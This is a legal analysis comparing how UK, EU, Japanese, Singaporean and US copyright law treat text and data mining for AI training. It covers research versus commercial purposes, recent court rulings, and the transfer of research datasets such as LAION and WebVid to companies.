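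The report also discusses narrower ideas, including statutory licensing, different rules for generative and non-generative AI, and exceptions focused on science and research, but recommends none of them. The effect of a research exception would depend almost entirely on whether it included commercial research. An exception limited to non-commercial research would add little to section 29A. If commercial research were included, C could claim the exception for much of what it does before launching a product, because training a new model usually involves experiments and uncertain results. Parliament would need a tighter definition of research than the one the Hamburg Regional Court used, which covered collecting data for others to study.

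The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had published a report twelve days earlier, on 6 March. It called for a "licensing-first" approach and rejected any broad new exception for commercial mining, with or without an opt-out. According to DLA Piper's summary, the committee thought such reforms would weaken the incentive to license training data. It also wanted the law to require developers to disclose in detail what they train on, including through confidential disclosures to a regulator. That proposal addresses part of the problem of proof, since nobody can question the purpose of a copy without knowing that it exists.

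Neither report changes the law, so commercial text and data miners in the UK still need a licence or another exception. They can also work abroad. Mishcon de Reya notes that most models now used in the UK were trained abroad, typically in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so section 29A may restrict a British university with an industrial sponsor more than it restricts a foreign company whose chatbot the university's students use.

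### Laws that allow commercial mining

The general TDM exception in Article 4 of the EU copyright directive allows copying for both commercial and non-commercial mining, so a court has to decide whether the activity is mining but not whether its purpose is commercial. The miner must have lawful access, respect opt-outs, and keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires.

Japan went further in 2018, when it rewrote Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act. The article permits any use of a work, to the extent necessary, if the user's purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example. A developer who has software count the words in a million novels is not enjoying their expression as a reader would. The article has no opt-out and no express requirement of lawful access, but it does not apply where the use would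 unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

Purpose still matters in Japan, but the law distinguishes analysis from enjoyment rather than research from business. This distinction can also be difficult to apply because the two purposes can exist together, as Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in guidance published in 2024. Under that guidance, a developer loses the exception if it also wants to reproduce the creative expression in the training material. The exception therefore doesn't cover someone who trains an image generator on one illustrator's drawings so that it will produce recognisable parts of them, even if the work is academic and free. The guidance also treats copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis as a typical case of unreasonable prejudice.

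Singapore's exception, section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, covers "computational data analysis". The definition includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, so it clearly covers AI training. Commercial users qualify, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Users must have lawful access to the works, must not use the copies for another purpose, and may supply them to others only to verify results or for collaborative research on the same subject. With some qualifications, the exception does not apply if the user knows that the source was an infringing copy.

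Singapore also makes contract terms void if they exclude or restrict this exception. Companies there therefore have a protection that the EU directive reserves for research organisations. Publishers can still control access. According to the Act's illustrations, someone who gets around a paywall or breaches a database's terms of use (other than terms the Act makes void) does not have lawful access.

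| Law | Commercial mining? | Can owners opt out? | Is a contractual ban on mining enforceable? | Other main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 29A | No | No | No, against qualifying research | Lawful access |
| EU, Article 4 | Yes | Yes | The directive does not prevent it | Lawful access |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Yes | No | The article has no rule on this | No purpose of enjoyment, no unreasonable prejudice |
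| Singapore, section 244 | Yes | No | No | Lawful access, restricted sharing |

### *Like Company v Google*

Legislators agreed on Article 4 before chatbots became popular, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether it covers training generative AI. The German appeal judges in the LAION case avoided the question. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* notes that they limited their reasoning to the preparation of data before training.

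The question reached the EU Court of Justice in a case brought by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher whose website had reported a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Rijo (2026) explains that a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, and the answer included a pool, with precise dimensions, that the article had not mentioned. Like Company sued Google under the right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, claiming that Google had used its articles both to train Gemini's models and to answer users. The Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

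Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The headline of Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) refers to his view that the chatbot's answers could infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. On training, his opinion favoured AI developers.

Szpunar advised the Court to reject the two training questions as inadmissible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons. Nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publisher's right would not apply to it anyway. Szpunar still answered the questions for completeness, and concluded that, as a rule, the general TDM exception permits developers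 to use protected works for training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that he sometimes gives "a provisional view only" on these hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases.

Szpunar began from the position that training involves copying protected works. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, had argued that training as such is not reproduction, because a language model encodes statistical patterns instead of fixing anyone's expression. If that were right, developers would not need an exception for the training itself. Bonadio argued in the alternative that Article 4 allows training unless there is a valid opt-out, and Szpunar agrees. Szpunar based his conclusion on the text, context and purpose of the exception. The text helps developers because the directive defines mining broadly.

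The harder obstacle was the three-step test, which every EU copyright exception has to pass. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has cited the test as a reason to doubt that the mining exceptions extend to generative AI. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* goes further and calls generative uses incompatible with the test, because free training may damage the market that copyright exists to protect if a model's output can replace the original work.

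Szpunar found that training passes all three steps. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) covers some of the economic assumptions behind this finding. Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce the income from it. He also observed that copyright does not protect owners from competition as such, and that negotiating with each owner would involve considerable transaction costs. He evidently did not think lost licence fees were enough to defeat the exception. That seems right, because any exception removes fees someone could otherwise have charged. But it is a less complete answer to the complaint about substitution, which also concerns sales of the original works.

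Schrepel, a competition law scholar, counted 34 claims about the market in Szpunar's opinion and found that 18 cite no source. He mainly criticizes Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain effectively with chatbot companies. Google uses the same bots for its search engine and for fetching articles to answer users' questions, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. This criticism is weaker for training, because a separate Google setting, Google-Extended, lets a website refuse training and stay in search results, and Szpunar accepted it as a valid opt-out.

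KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) describes two limits that the opinion attaches to the exception. Developers may not circumvent technical protection or collect material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar named robots.txt, a website's file of instructions for bots, as a common way to opt out. He thought even a sentence in a site's terms of use could suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This is more generous to rightholders than the German appeal ruling against Kneschke, though perhaps not for a photograph downloaded in 2021, when crawlers were much worse at interpreting ordinary English.

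The Court had not ruled or set a date by the start of December 2026, and the opinion does not bind its judges. In May, *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) had urged them to be cautious with the case. If the judges accept the advice that the training questions are inadmissible, they will probably not answer them, and Szpunar's provisional view will remain the best indication of EU law until another case arrives. The LAION dispute could be that case if Germany's Federal Court of Justice refers it.

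### What research status is still worth

If Szpunar is right, C can train commercial models in the EU on anything it can lawfully read, unless the owners have opted out. N's research status would then still matter, but less than it first appeared.

The most valuable part of research status is freedom from opt-outs, which the European Copyright Society (2025) confirms apply only to the general exception. As more rightholders opt out, the share of the web that C can use will shrink, while N's stays the same. KIberblick mentions a common robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect, which should make refusing easier. N also doesn't have to find out who has refused. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, says that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that miners struggle to tell what they have to respect.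 Research status is therefore most valuable for the works whose owners object most strongly, and these works also give a company the most reason to want a friendly research organisation.

Being allowed to store copies for longer is a less valuable advantage. If others may want to check a published study, N can keep its copies years longer than C could. But a company that trains a new model every few months can argue that it always needs the data for the next one, and the directive sets no maximum storage period.

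Unlike the general exception, the research exception overrides contract terms that prohibit mining, which matters mainly for material behind paywalls. N and C both need a subscription to use a paywalled newspaper archive, but if the subscription terms prohibit mining, only N can ignore the prohibition.

Oddly, N's advantages do not extend to software, because Article 3 does not cover the copying of computer programs. To mine source code without a licence, N has to use the general exception in Article 4 and respect opt-outs like any company, even when it is plainly doing science.

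The value of research status also depends on the country. In Singapore and Japan, N would gain very little from it, because C already has a broad exception that rightsholders cannot opt out of. In the UK, nearly everything depends on having a non-commercial purpose, because commercial miners have no general exception. Creative Commons has asked the EU for a mandatory research exception that contracts and technical barriers could not override. It would have no commercial restriction, partly to help public-private partnerships. Under that exception, C could claim most of N's privileges itself whenever it could show that it was doing research.

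## How American fair use weighs research against commerce

The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining. If N and C were American, both would have to rely on fair use, a general defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act. Anyone can use this defence, whether or not they qualify as a research organisation. But a lab can rarely be sure in advance that fair use covers its work, because a judge decides afterwards by weighing four factors.

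### The four factors

Section 107 tells courts to consider:

- why and how the defendant used the work, including whether the use is "of a commercial nature or is for nonprofit educational purposes";
- the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a list of facts;
- how much of the work the defendant copied;
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Section 107 of the Copyright Act includes research in its examples of purposes that fair use can serve, and it doesn't limit this to non-commercial research. But a research purpose doesn't make a use fair by itself, and courts still have to weigh all four factors.

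Commercial purpose is one consideration within one factor of the fair use test. It mattered more in 1984, when the Supreme Court wrote that commercial uses were presumptively unfair. The Court abandoned that presumption ten years later, in a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". Judges now look first at whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Commercial purpose counts less against a use that is more transformative.

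In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that whether a use is commercial depends mainly on whether the user profits from exploiting the work without paying the customary price. A nonprofit that saves money by copying books instead of buying them could therefore count as a commercial user. A commercial purpose rules out the UK's section 29A exception, but an American judge weighs it alongside the other fair use factors.

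### Texaco's scientists and the Internet Archive

Two appeals from New York show that the copier's identity can matter little. The defendant in the first was the oil company Texaco, which employed several hundred research scientists. One of them, the chemical engineer Donald Chickering, had photocopies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* in his files. Texaco and the publishers who sued it agreed to limit the trial to his files so that it would not have to cover every scientist's.

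In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for the publishers by two votes to one. The majority considered Texaco's profits but thought the link between them and the photocopies "somewhat attenuated". Texaco did not sell the copies, and its scientist Chickering might never have turned his reading into a product.

Texaco lost mainly because Chickering copied the articles whole, for the same purpose as any subscriber, and filed most of them away in case he needed them later. The publishers also had a licensing scheme, run by the Copyright Clearance Center, so the judges counted the unpaid licence fees as harm to the market. They confined their ruling to systematic copying by an institution. The dissenting judge thought that photocopying was part of how scientists do research.

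The defendant in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) was a nonprofit that scanned printed books and lent the scans to readers for free, normally limiting loans to the number of printed copies it or its partner libraries held. Four publishers sued over 127 books. The trial judge thought the lending was commercial, partly because the Archive solicited donations on its website, but the Second Circuit held that it was non-commercial.

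The Archive still lost, including on the factor that considers the purpose of the use. Its scans let people read the same books in full, the same purpose for which publishers sell books and e-book licences. A free substitute can harm a market as much as a paid one, so being a charity did not help the Archive much.

For a hybrid lab, *Texaco* is the more worrying of the two cases. It shows that a company can lose a fair use case over copies that a scientist made for real research, even if they were used only internally.

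### *Huckabee v. Bloomberg*

As one would expect from a hybrid lab, Bloomberg, the financial data company, has argued that it copied for research and sold nothing. In March 2023 its researchers published a paper about BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. They had trained it on Bloomberg's financial documents and on public datasets, including the Pile, a large collection of text from the research group EleutherAI. The Pile included Books3, a set of more than 180,000 books from a pirate site.

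Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, and several other authors sued Meta, Microsoft, EleutherAI and Bloomberg in New York that October. The claims against Meta and Microsoft moved to California and the authors dropped EleutherAI, which left only Bloomberg in the New York case.

Bloomberg asked the court to dismiss the case before any exchange of evidence. It argued that the copying was fair because BloombergGPT was a "not-for-commercial-use AI model" and part of its internal research. Some public facts fit that description. Bloomberg described its methods at length in the paper, and it neither released the model nor sold access to it. But Bloomberg also said in its 2023 announcement that the model would help improve its existing language tools and make better use of the data on the Bloomberg Terminal, the service its customers pay for.

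In November 2025, Judge Margaret Garnett refused to decide fair use without a factual record. On a motion to dismiss, she had to accept the version of events given by the authors suing Bloomberg, so the company could win only if their own complaint showed that the use was fair, and it did not. Only Bloomberg's files can show who used the model, whether product engineers learned from it, and what the executives who paid for it expected to get.

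The decision shows how little a research purpose may help a defendant early in an American case, though it leaves largely open whether Bloomberg's use was non-commercial. A German university can defeat a claim by showing that it meets the conditions of section 60d, but an American lab with an equally scientific project may first have to hand over years of internal documents. The expense may put the defendant out of business. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that Thomson Reuters sued over AI training, closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, five years before an appeals court decided whether its use was fair.

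If Judge Garnett reaches the question, *Texaco* binds her. Bloomberg can use part of that decision, because an unsold research model is at least as far from a sale as Chickering's photocopies were. But Bloomberg would probably do better to argue that training a model on a book is a very different use from reading it. Texaco had no such argument, and two judges in California had accepted it for openly commercial models a few months before her decision.

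### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Both California rulings came in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Anthropic was earning over a billion dollars a year from Claude, but Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use.

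Alsup treated building the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification, and he did not excuse it. Anthropic had kept the books for general purposes, including books it had decided not to train on. He doubted that anyone could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was on sale, and he named research as one of the purposes that would not be enough. A professor who pirated books for research would therefore have faced the same problem as Anthropic, which later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

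In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria treated Meta's purpose as commercial even though it released its open-weight Llama models for free, and noted that Meta expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years. The purpose factor still favoured Meta because he had no serious doubt that the training was highly transformative.

Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about the pirate sites. He thought the downloading had to be judged in light of what Meta ultimately planned to do with the books. But he was much more worried about the market, because a model that can produce endless competing books might dilute demand for books written by people. He expected many AI companies to lose on this argument. Meta won because the authors suing it had offered almost no evidence of such dilution. He also suggested that training for a nonprofit purpose, such as medical research,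 might be fair use even if it caused some dilution.

That remark gives commerciality a clearer role than anything else in the two rulings. When a transformative use seriously harms the market, a judge has to decide how much harm the public should tolerate, and the harm is easier to tolerate from a cancer project than from a chatbot subscription. But the remark was not necessary to the decision, and other judges may not adopt it.

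### Two start-ups in the Third Circuit

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and it reached the opposite result from the California judges. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from judgments. The contractors who prepared its training material wrote about 25,000 memos, many with questions based on Westlaw's headnotes.

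The trial judge had largely refused to rule against Ross in 2023 because the facts were in dispute, but did so in February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability, in Ross appeal*, reported that the appeal judges spent much of the oral argument in June 2026 on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Ross had plainly copied for business, and Montgomery-Reeves mentions that it was for-profit, charged prices similar to Westlaw's and advertised itself as an alternative. But when she summarises why Ross lost, she refers to its plan to become a direct competitor by using the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

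*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each factor. Ross pointed out that its users never saw the headnotes, which were used only for training. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, then considered the purpose of the training. Because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could also have written its own questions from about ten million free judgments, but it used the headnotes because that was easier.

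Five months earlier, the Third Circuit had ruled for another for-profit start-up, UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes. UpCodes had posted ASTM's technical standards, which many of those codes incorporate. ASTM, a standards body, objected that UpCodes had copied its standards for a commercial purpose. In a ruling available on FindLaw, the court agreed with the trial judge that the copying was probably fair. UpCodes' profit motive was relevant but counted for less because people could read the standards without paying, and the company's revenue came from extra features.

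*Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?*, a post on Terry Hart's blog Copyhype, criticizes that reasoning. The post may be right that a free tier should not help a company merely because it is a clever way to sell subscriptions.

 

But section 107 requires judges to consider whether a use is commercial, which is hard to do without looking at how the user makes money. The free tier also gave people access to rules they must follow, which is a benefit in itself.

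UpCodes and Ross were both start-ups seeking a profit, so the profit motive can't explain why only Ross lost. Ross lost because it used a competitor's editorial work to replace that competitor, while UpCodes helped people read the law they have to obey. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, Kevin Madigan (2026) sees the *Ross* ruling as a warning to chatbot companies. Brinsa is more careful because Ross's system generated no text of its own. A chatbot also does many things that a novel does not, whereas Ross's product did roughly one thing, which Westlaw already did.

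### OpenAI's research years

The litigation against OpenAI in New York raises the question of timing more directly. Bestselling authors and the Authors Guild say that OpenAI copied their books. In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when nobody seriously disputes the facts. Some of the copying took place when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and more of it took place before ChatGPT existed.

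OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes OpenAI in 2015 as a research lab. Its scientists published papers and trained their first two GPT models on web text and self-published books. The lab then needed more varied data "to advance its research", and used books from the pirate site Library Genesis to train GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-3.5 in 2021. According to OpenAI, even ChatGPT began as a free "research preview", which it intended to wind down once it had learned enough from users.

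The authors' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) covers the same years. It says that OpenAI had "commercial ambitions from the outset" and cites a 2017 statement by co-founder Greg Brockman, which is redacted in the public version. An employee downloaded books from Library Genesis in October and November 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion the following June, and employees later downloaded more books from the site. According to the memorandum, OpenAI changed the internal names "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2" when it published its GPT-3 paper.

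Only the 2018 downloads clearly date from when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit. OpenAI trained GPT-3 after creating its capped-profit company, and began selling access to the model in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Copying "before ChatGPT" may therefore have happened after OpenAI had started a business.

OpenAI makes surprisingly little use of its research history in its legal defence. It argues that commerciality hardly matters, because courts have found fair use for some of the most profitable companies in history, including Google, and because any one book was a tiny part of the training data. It does not argue that its early copying was non-commercial. This is probably wise, because a judge who accepted the research argument might excuse only the 2018 downloads, and OpenAI needs a defence that also covers GPT-4.

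The two sides also disagree about whether to analyze the copying as a whole. OpenAI wants Stein to treat downloading and training as one use with a single transformative purpose, as Chhabria did in *Kadrey*. The authors want him to examine each act of copying separately, which is closer to Alsup's approach in *Bartz*.

Each approach has a drawback for the side that favours it. If the 2018 downloads take their purpose from the later models, they share the models' commercial purpose as well as their transformative one. If Stein judges the downloads separately, as the authors ask, he is looking at a nonprofit research lab that collected data before it had a product. The authors answer that the lab was obtaining for free what it would normally have had to buy. Under *Harper & Row*, that can be commercial even when a nonprofit does it, and *Hachette* suggests that the authors could win the point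 about purpose even if the copying was not commercial. OpenAI's nonprofit status would therefore probably help it least with the 2018 downloads, the only copying that clearly took place in its nonprofit years.

The US government supports OpenAI. On 1 September the Justice Department told Stein that training language models on copyrighted works is transformative and generally fair, and that he should assess it separately from anything the models later produce. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, who broadly agrees, notes that Stein is free to ignore the government's view. The Copyright Alliance has filed a brief supporting the authors, citing the *Ross* ruling and arguing that AI training has no transformative purpose.

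### Does it matter that universities did it first?

Edward Lee, a law professor, makes the fullest argument for giving weight to the research side of AI in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025). He points out that university researchers, rather than companies, developed the practice of training on unlicensed works. They did so over many years, because a system meant to recognise pictures or handle language has to learn from a great many examples, most of them under copyright. Research is one of the purposes listed in section 107. Lee argues that a company training models to develop the technology further is continuing that work, and that courts should recognise its purpose as legitimate even when the researcher works for a company.

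This view helps correct the idea that AI training began with companies taking other people's work for profit. It also fits the statute, which does not limit research to universities. And it would spare judges from sorting scientists by employer, which makes little sense when scientists move between universities and companies all the time.

Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) took the opposing view in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, which fifteen professors filed in support of Thomson Reuters in the *Ross* appeal. They argued that a court should look to the ultimate use of the copies, and that training a competing product is commercial. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly about purpose. Ross began as an idea that three computer science students at the University of Toronto had for an IBM competition, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves recounts in her account of the facts, but this academic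 origin did not help the company's case.

University practice doesn't entirely support Lee either. The researchers behind ImageNet, the labelled image collection that did most to start the current period of AI, allowed downloads only for non-commercial research and education. They evidently thought their justification might not cover a company. Photographers and publishers also had little reason to sue professors whose models competed with nobody, so their silence in those years is weak evidence that they would have accepted the same copying by a business. The US Copyright Office has considered what should happen when a company later trains on a dataset that researchers collected.

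Lee's history shows that training can be research, but not that a particular training run was, and a run may have mixed purposes from the start. Sag suggests a more workable approach while discussing a different question, how training relates to output. He regards the two as separate uses, but thinks that what a developer does with its outputs can be evidence about the training. His example is a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. It would be artificial to ignore those imitations when deciding why someone copied the books. A court could likewise treat later sales as evidence about the purpose of earlier research. A product launch three weeks after an experiment is rather good evidence that the experiment was commercial, though a launch three years later does not prove that it was.

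### N and C in an American court

The photographer in the hypothetical case would not have to prove who controls whom, because fair use has no test for decisive influence. Her opt-out would not decide the case either, because section 107 has no rule about opt-outs. She would sue both N and C, and much would depend on whether the judge gave more weight to the research or to the commercial use that followed.

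| Activity | If the research purpose carries weight | If the eventual use decides |
|---|---|---|
| N assembles the dataset | Helps N, which is a nonprofit and charges nobody | Helps N less if it chose the pictures to suit C's product |
| C trains the free model | Helps C if it publishes its methods and results | Commercial if the free model is there to attract customers |
| C builds the paid version | Helps very little, because this is mostly product development | Commercial, so C has to rely on the use being transformative |
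| C uses the stronger version in its own research | Helps C, as Bloomberg hopes it will in *Huckabee* | Depends on whether the findings go into the product |

None of these entries decides the case. Even where the use is commercial, C can cite *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and argue that teaching a model what hands look like is very different from selling a photograph of hands. The photographer would cite *Ross* and argue that if C's customers use its model to make the kind of stock pictures they used to license from her, the ultimate purposes are similar and the harm falls on her own market. She would also have to answer the Justice Department's argument that copyright does not protect creators from competition by new works that copy nothing of theirs. A California judge and a Philadelphia judge might well disagree about which cases are closest to this one.

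N's position depends on what it distributes. If it publishes only links and descriptions, as LAION does, it gives nobody a substitute for the photographs. If it distributes the photographs themselves, it begins to resemble the Internet Archive, and its charitable status will do little to protect it.

C would therefore gain much less in the United States than in the EU from having a nonprofit collect the data, because a judge can look at the whole arrangement and ask what the pictures were for. This flexibility makes fair use harder to exploit through corporate structure, but it also leaves scientists with no product in mind less able to predict the result.

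American law has a fixed rule on damages for some nonprofits. A copyright owner who registered in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Section 504(c)(2) of the Copyright Act requires a court to waive these sums for a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive that copied a work in the reasonable belief that its use was fair. For a dataset of several million pictures, that rule could be worth more to a nonprofit than anything it gains under the four factors. C could not use it, and N would first have to persuade a judge that it is a library, an archive or a school, even though it scrapes the web to build training data.

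## When companies use what researchers collected

N can defend its copying as research and C can defend its own as training, but the photographer mainly objects to the handover between them. Andy Baio, an American technologist and blogger, called such handovers "data laundering" in September 2022. In his account, universities and nonprofits collect material under rules meant for research, and companies build products from it without having to answer for how it was collected.

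The phrase "data laundering" borrows from money laundering, so it both describes a transfer of material from researchers to businesses and implies that somebody arranged it to escape copyright. Anyone can check published papers for the transfer, but showing that it was arranged for that purpose is much harder because it requires evidence of intent.

### Three chains from research to industry

Baio's main example began at the University of Oxford. In *Frozen in Time* (2021), Bain, Nagrani and colleagues presented WebVid-2M, a set of 2.5 million videos with captions, scraped from the web to train a system for finding videos by description. They wrote that the UK's exceptions for non-commercial research authorised the collection, and cited the government's general guidance without naming a section of the Act. They also built a larger version, WebVid-10M, and published its captions and links.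 Baio traced the clips to Shutterstock, which sells stock footage. A British research council, the Royal Society and a Google fellowship paid for the Oxford work.

Meta used the larger set the following year. *Make-A-Video* (2022) describes a system that turns a sentence into a short video. Meta's researchers trained its image models on 2.3 billion English-language pairs from LAION, and its video models on WebVid-10M and 10 million clips from another research collection, HD-VILA-100M. They presented their use of public datasets as an advantage because earlier teams had trained on private collections.

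Meta therefore used material that researchers had collected under a non-commercial exception. There is little sign that Meta planned the collection. WebVid's creators do not list Meta among their funders, and the Make-A-Video paper came out 17 months after WebVid's. Meta also presented Make-A-Video, Baio's main example, as research and did not sell it at the time.

Stability AI helped pay for a LAION dataset that was later used to train a product it sold. In *LAION-5B* (2022), Schuhmann and colleagues name Stability AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as sponsors and thank both for "continuous financial support". Volunteers built the dataset, and a publicly funded German supercomputing centre provided computing time. LAION released the dataset at the end of March 2022. That August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on subsets of the dataset,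 and sold access through a web service called DreamStudio.

LAION's advice on commercial use did not match its licence. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended "academic use-only" and warned against putting models trained on the unfiltered dataset into production, citing the dataset's biases rather than copyright. But they released their list under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use.

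Artists suing Stability AI allege that LAION had engineers from Stability AI and Google, and that Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, funded the dataset behind Stable Diffusion (Moreno, 2024, *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question*). Mostaque called himself "the biggest backer of LAION" in 2022, but the artists say he retreated from that claim after they sued.

In the Hamburg case, LAION denied receiving money from a company that the judgment does not name. It is unclear whether this denial conflicts with LAION's thanks to its sponsors. The sponsorship suggests that Stability AI wanted the dataset to exist, but it does not show that Stability AI wanted a nonprofit to do the copying because it would have a better legal defence.

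Common Crawl is even harder to portray as a front for AI companies. Gil Elbaz, who had co-founded a company that Google bought, started it in 2007, long before work on ChatGPT began. By January 2024 it had archived about 240 billion web pages, which it offers for free. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes Common Crawl's claims to be the primary training dataset for every large language model and to have contributed 82% of the raw tokens, or pieces of text, used to train GPT-3. LAION also took its image addresses from Common Crawl.

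Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, told Moreno that Elbaz had been Common Crawl's only patron. The journalist Alex Reisner later reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given it $250,000 in 2023. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts Reisner's finding that Common Crawl was supplying AI companies with paywalled news articles. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Skrenta rejected several of Reisner's claims as false and misleading, including that Common Crawl had lied to publishers.

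In one of these disputes, The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles. Reisner found many of them still in the archive. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* quotes a Times spokesperson who understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of them. Common Crawl said it had done what was technically possible. If Reisner is right, Common Crawl has copied and kept material it should not have, but that is not evidence that AI companies use Common Crawl to avoid liability.

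### One photograph, from website to subscription

Suppose N is a research organisation in Germany that publishes only links, as LAION does, and C also trains its models in Germany. The photographer's picture is on an agency's website that has a valid opt-out.

| Step | Who copies the picture? | Which rules apply? | Does N's research exemption help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N downloads the picture to check its caption | N | Section 60d | Yes |
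| N publishes the picture's address and caption | Nobody | Rules on linking | N does not need it for the picture |
| C downloads the picture and trains on it | C | General TDM exception, with opt-outs | No |
| C gives away the trained model | C and everyone who downloads it, if the model contains the picture | Ordinary copyright | No |
| A customer pays C to generate a picture | Possibly C or the customer, if the result closely resembles hers | Ordinary copyright | No |

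The photographer's opt-out cannot prevent N from copying the picture, but it can prevent C from doing so. C makes a new copy when it downloads the picture, and that copy needs its own justification because N's exemption covers only N. C cannot rely on the Hamburg judgments either, because they did not cover training.

C cannot tell from a list like LAION's which owners have refused. Each entry in *LAION-5B* includes the picture's address, caption, dimensions and a few automatic scores, such as the probability of a watermark, but does not record opt-outs. LAION assumed that website owners had consented to crawling if their robots.txt files did not forbid it. A company that relied on the list alone could easily copy millions of pictures unlawfully.

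C could escape the German rules by training abroad. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London, but by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of its case, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that early versions of Stability AI's model were trained on Amazon's cloud servers outside the UK. The territorial limits of copyright would have helped Stability AI just as much if it had collected the pictures itself.

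### Passing on files and publishing links

If a university copies pictures under the UK's exception for non-commercial text and data analysis, it infringes copyright by giving the files to a company unless the copyright owner has authorised the transfer. Under section 29A(2) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the same rule applies even if the recipient is another university that wants to repeat the analysis. If someone sells the copies or rents them out, the law treats them as infringing copies.

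German law is more permissive, since section 60d lets researchers share copies with a joint research group or with people checking their work. They must end that access when the joint research or the check is finished. A company's scientists could perhaps belong to such a group, but the company could not use the copies to build a product, because the section allows the sharing only for the research.

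These limits explain why so many research datasets consist of links. A user of LAION-5B has to fetch every picture from its original website, but LAION's free software can download the whole collection in about a week on ten machines, according to Schuhmann and colleagues. Fetching the pictures again has some legal benefit for photographers, because a company can't download pictures that their owners have removed and has to respect opt-outs added after LAION's visit.

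Even a list of links contains some copied material. WebVid's captions average 12 words, and some are much longer and rather poetic. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU Court of Justice held that copyright can protect an eleven-word extract if the extract expresses its author's own intellectual creation. The caption "Cockatoos on the fence" surely does not qualify, but a few of the longer ones might.

Linking can also infringe copyright if the linked site has posted a work illegally. In *GS Media* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that courts should presume that people who post such links for profit know the work was posted illegally, but it did not extend this presumption to people who link without seeking profit. C would therefore take a greater risk than N by publishing the same list, although nobody knows how a court would apply the presumption to five billion links.

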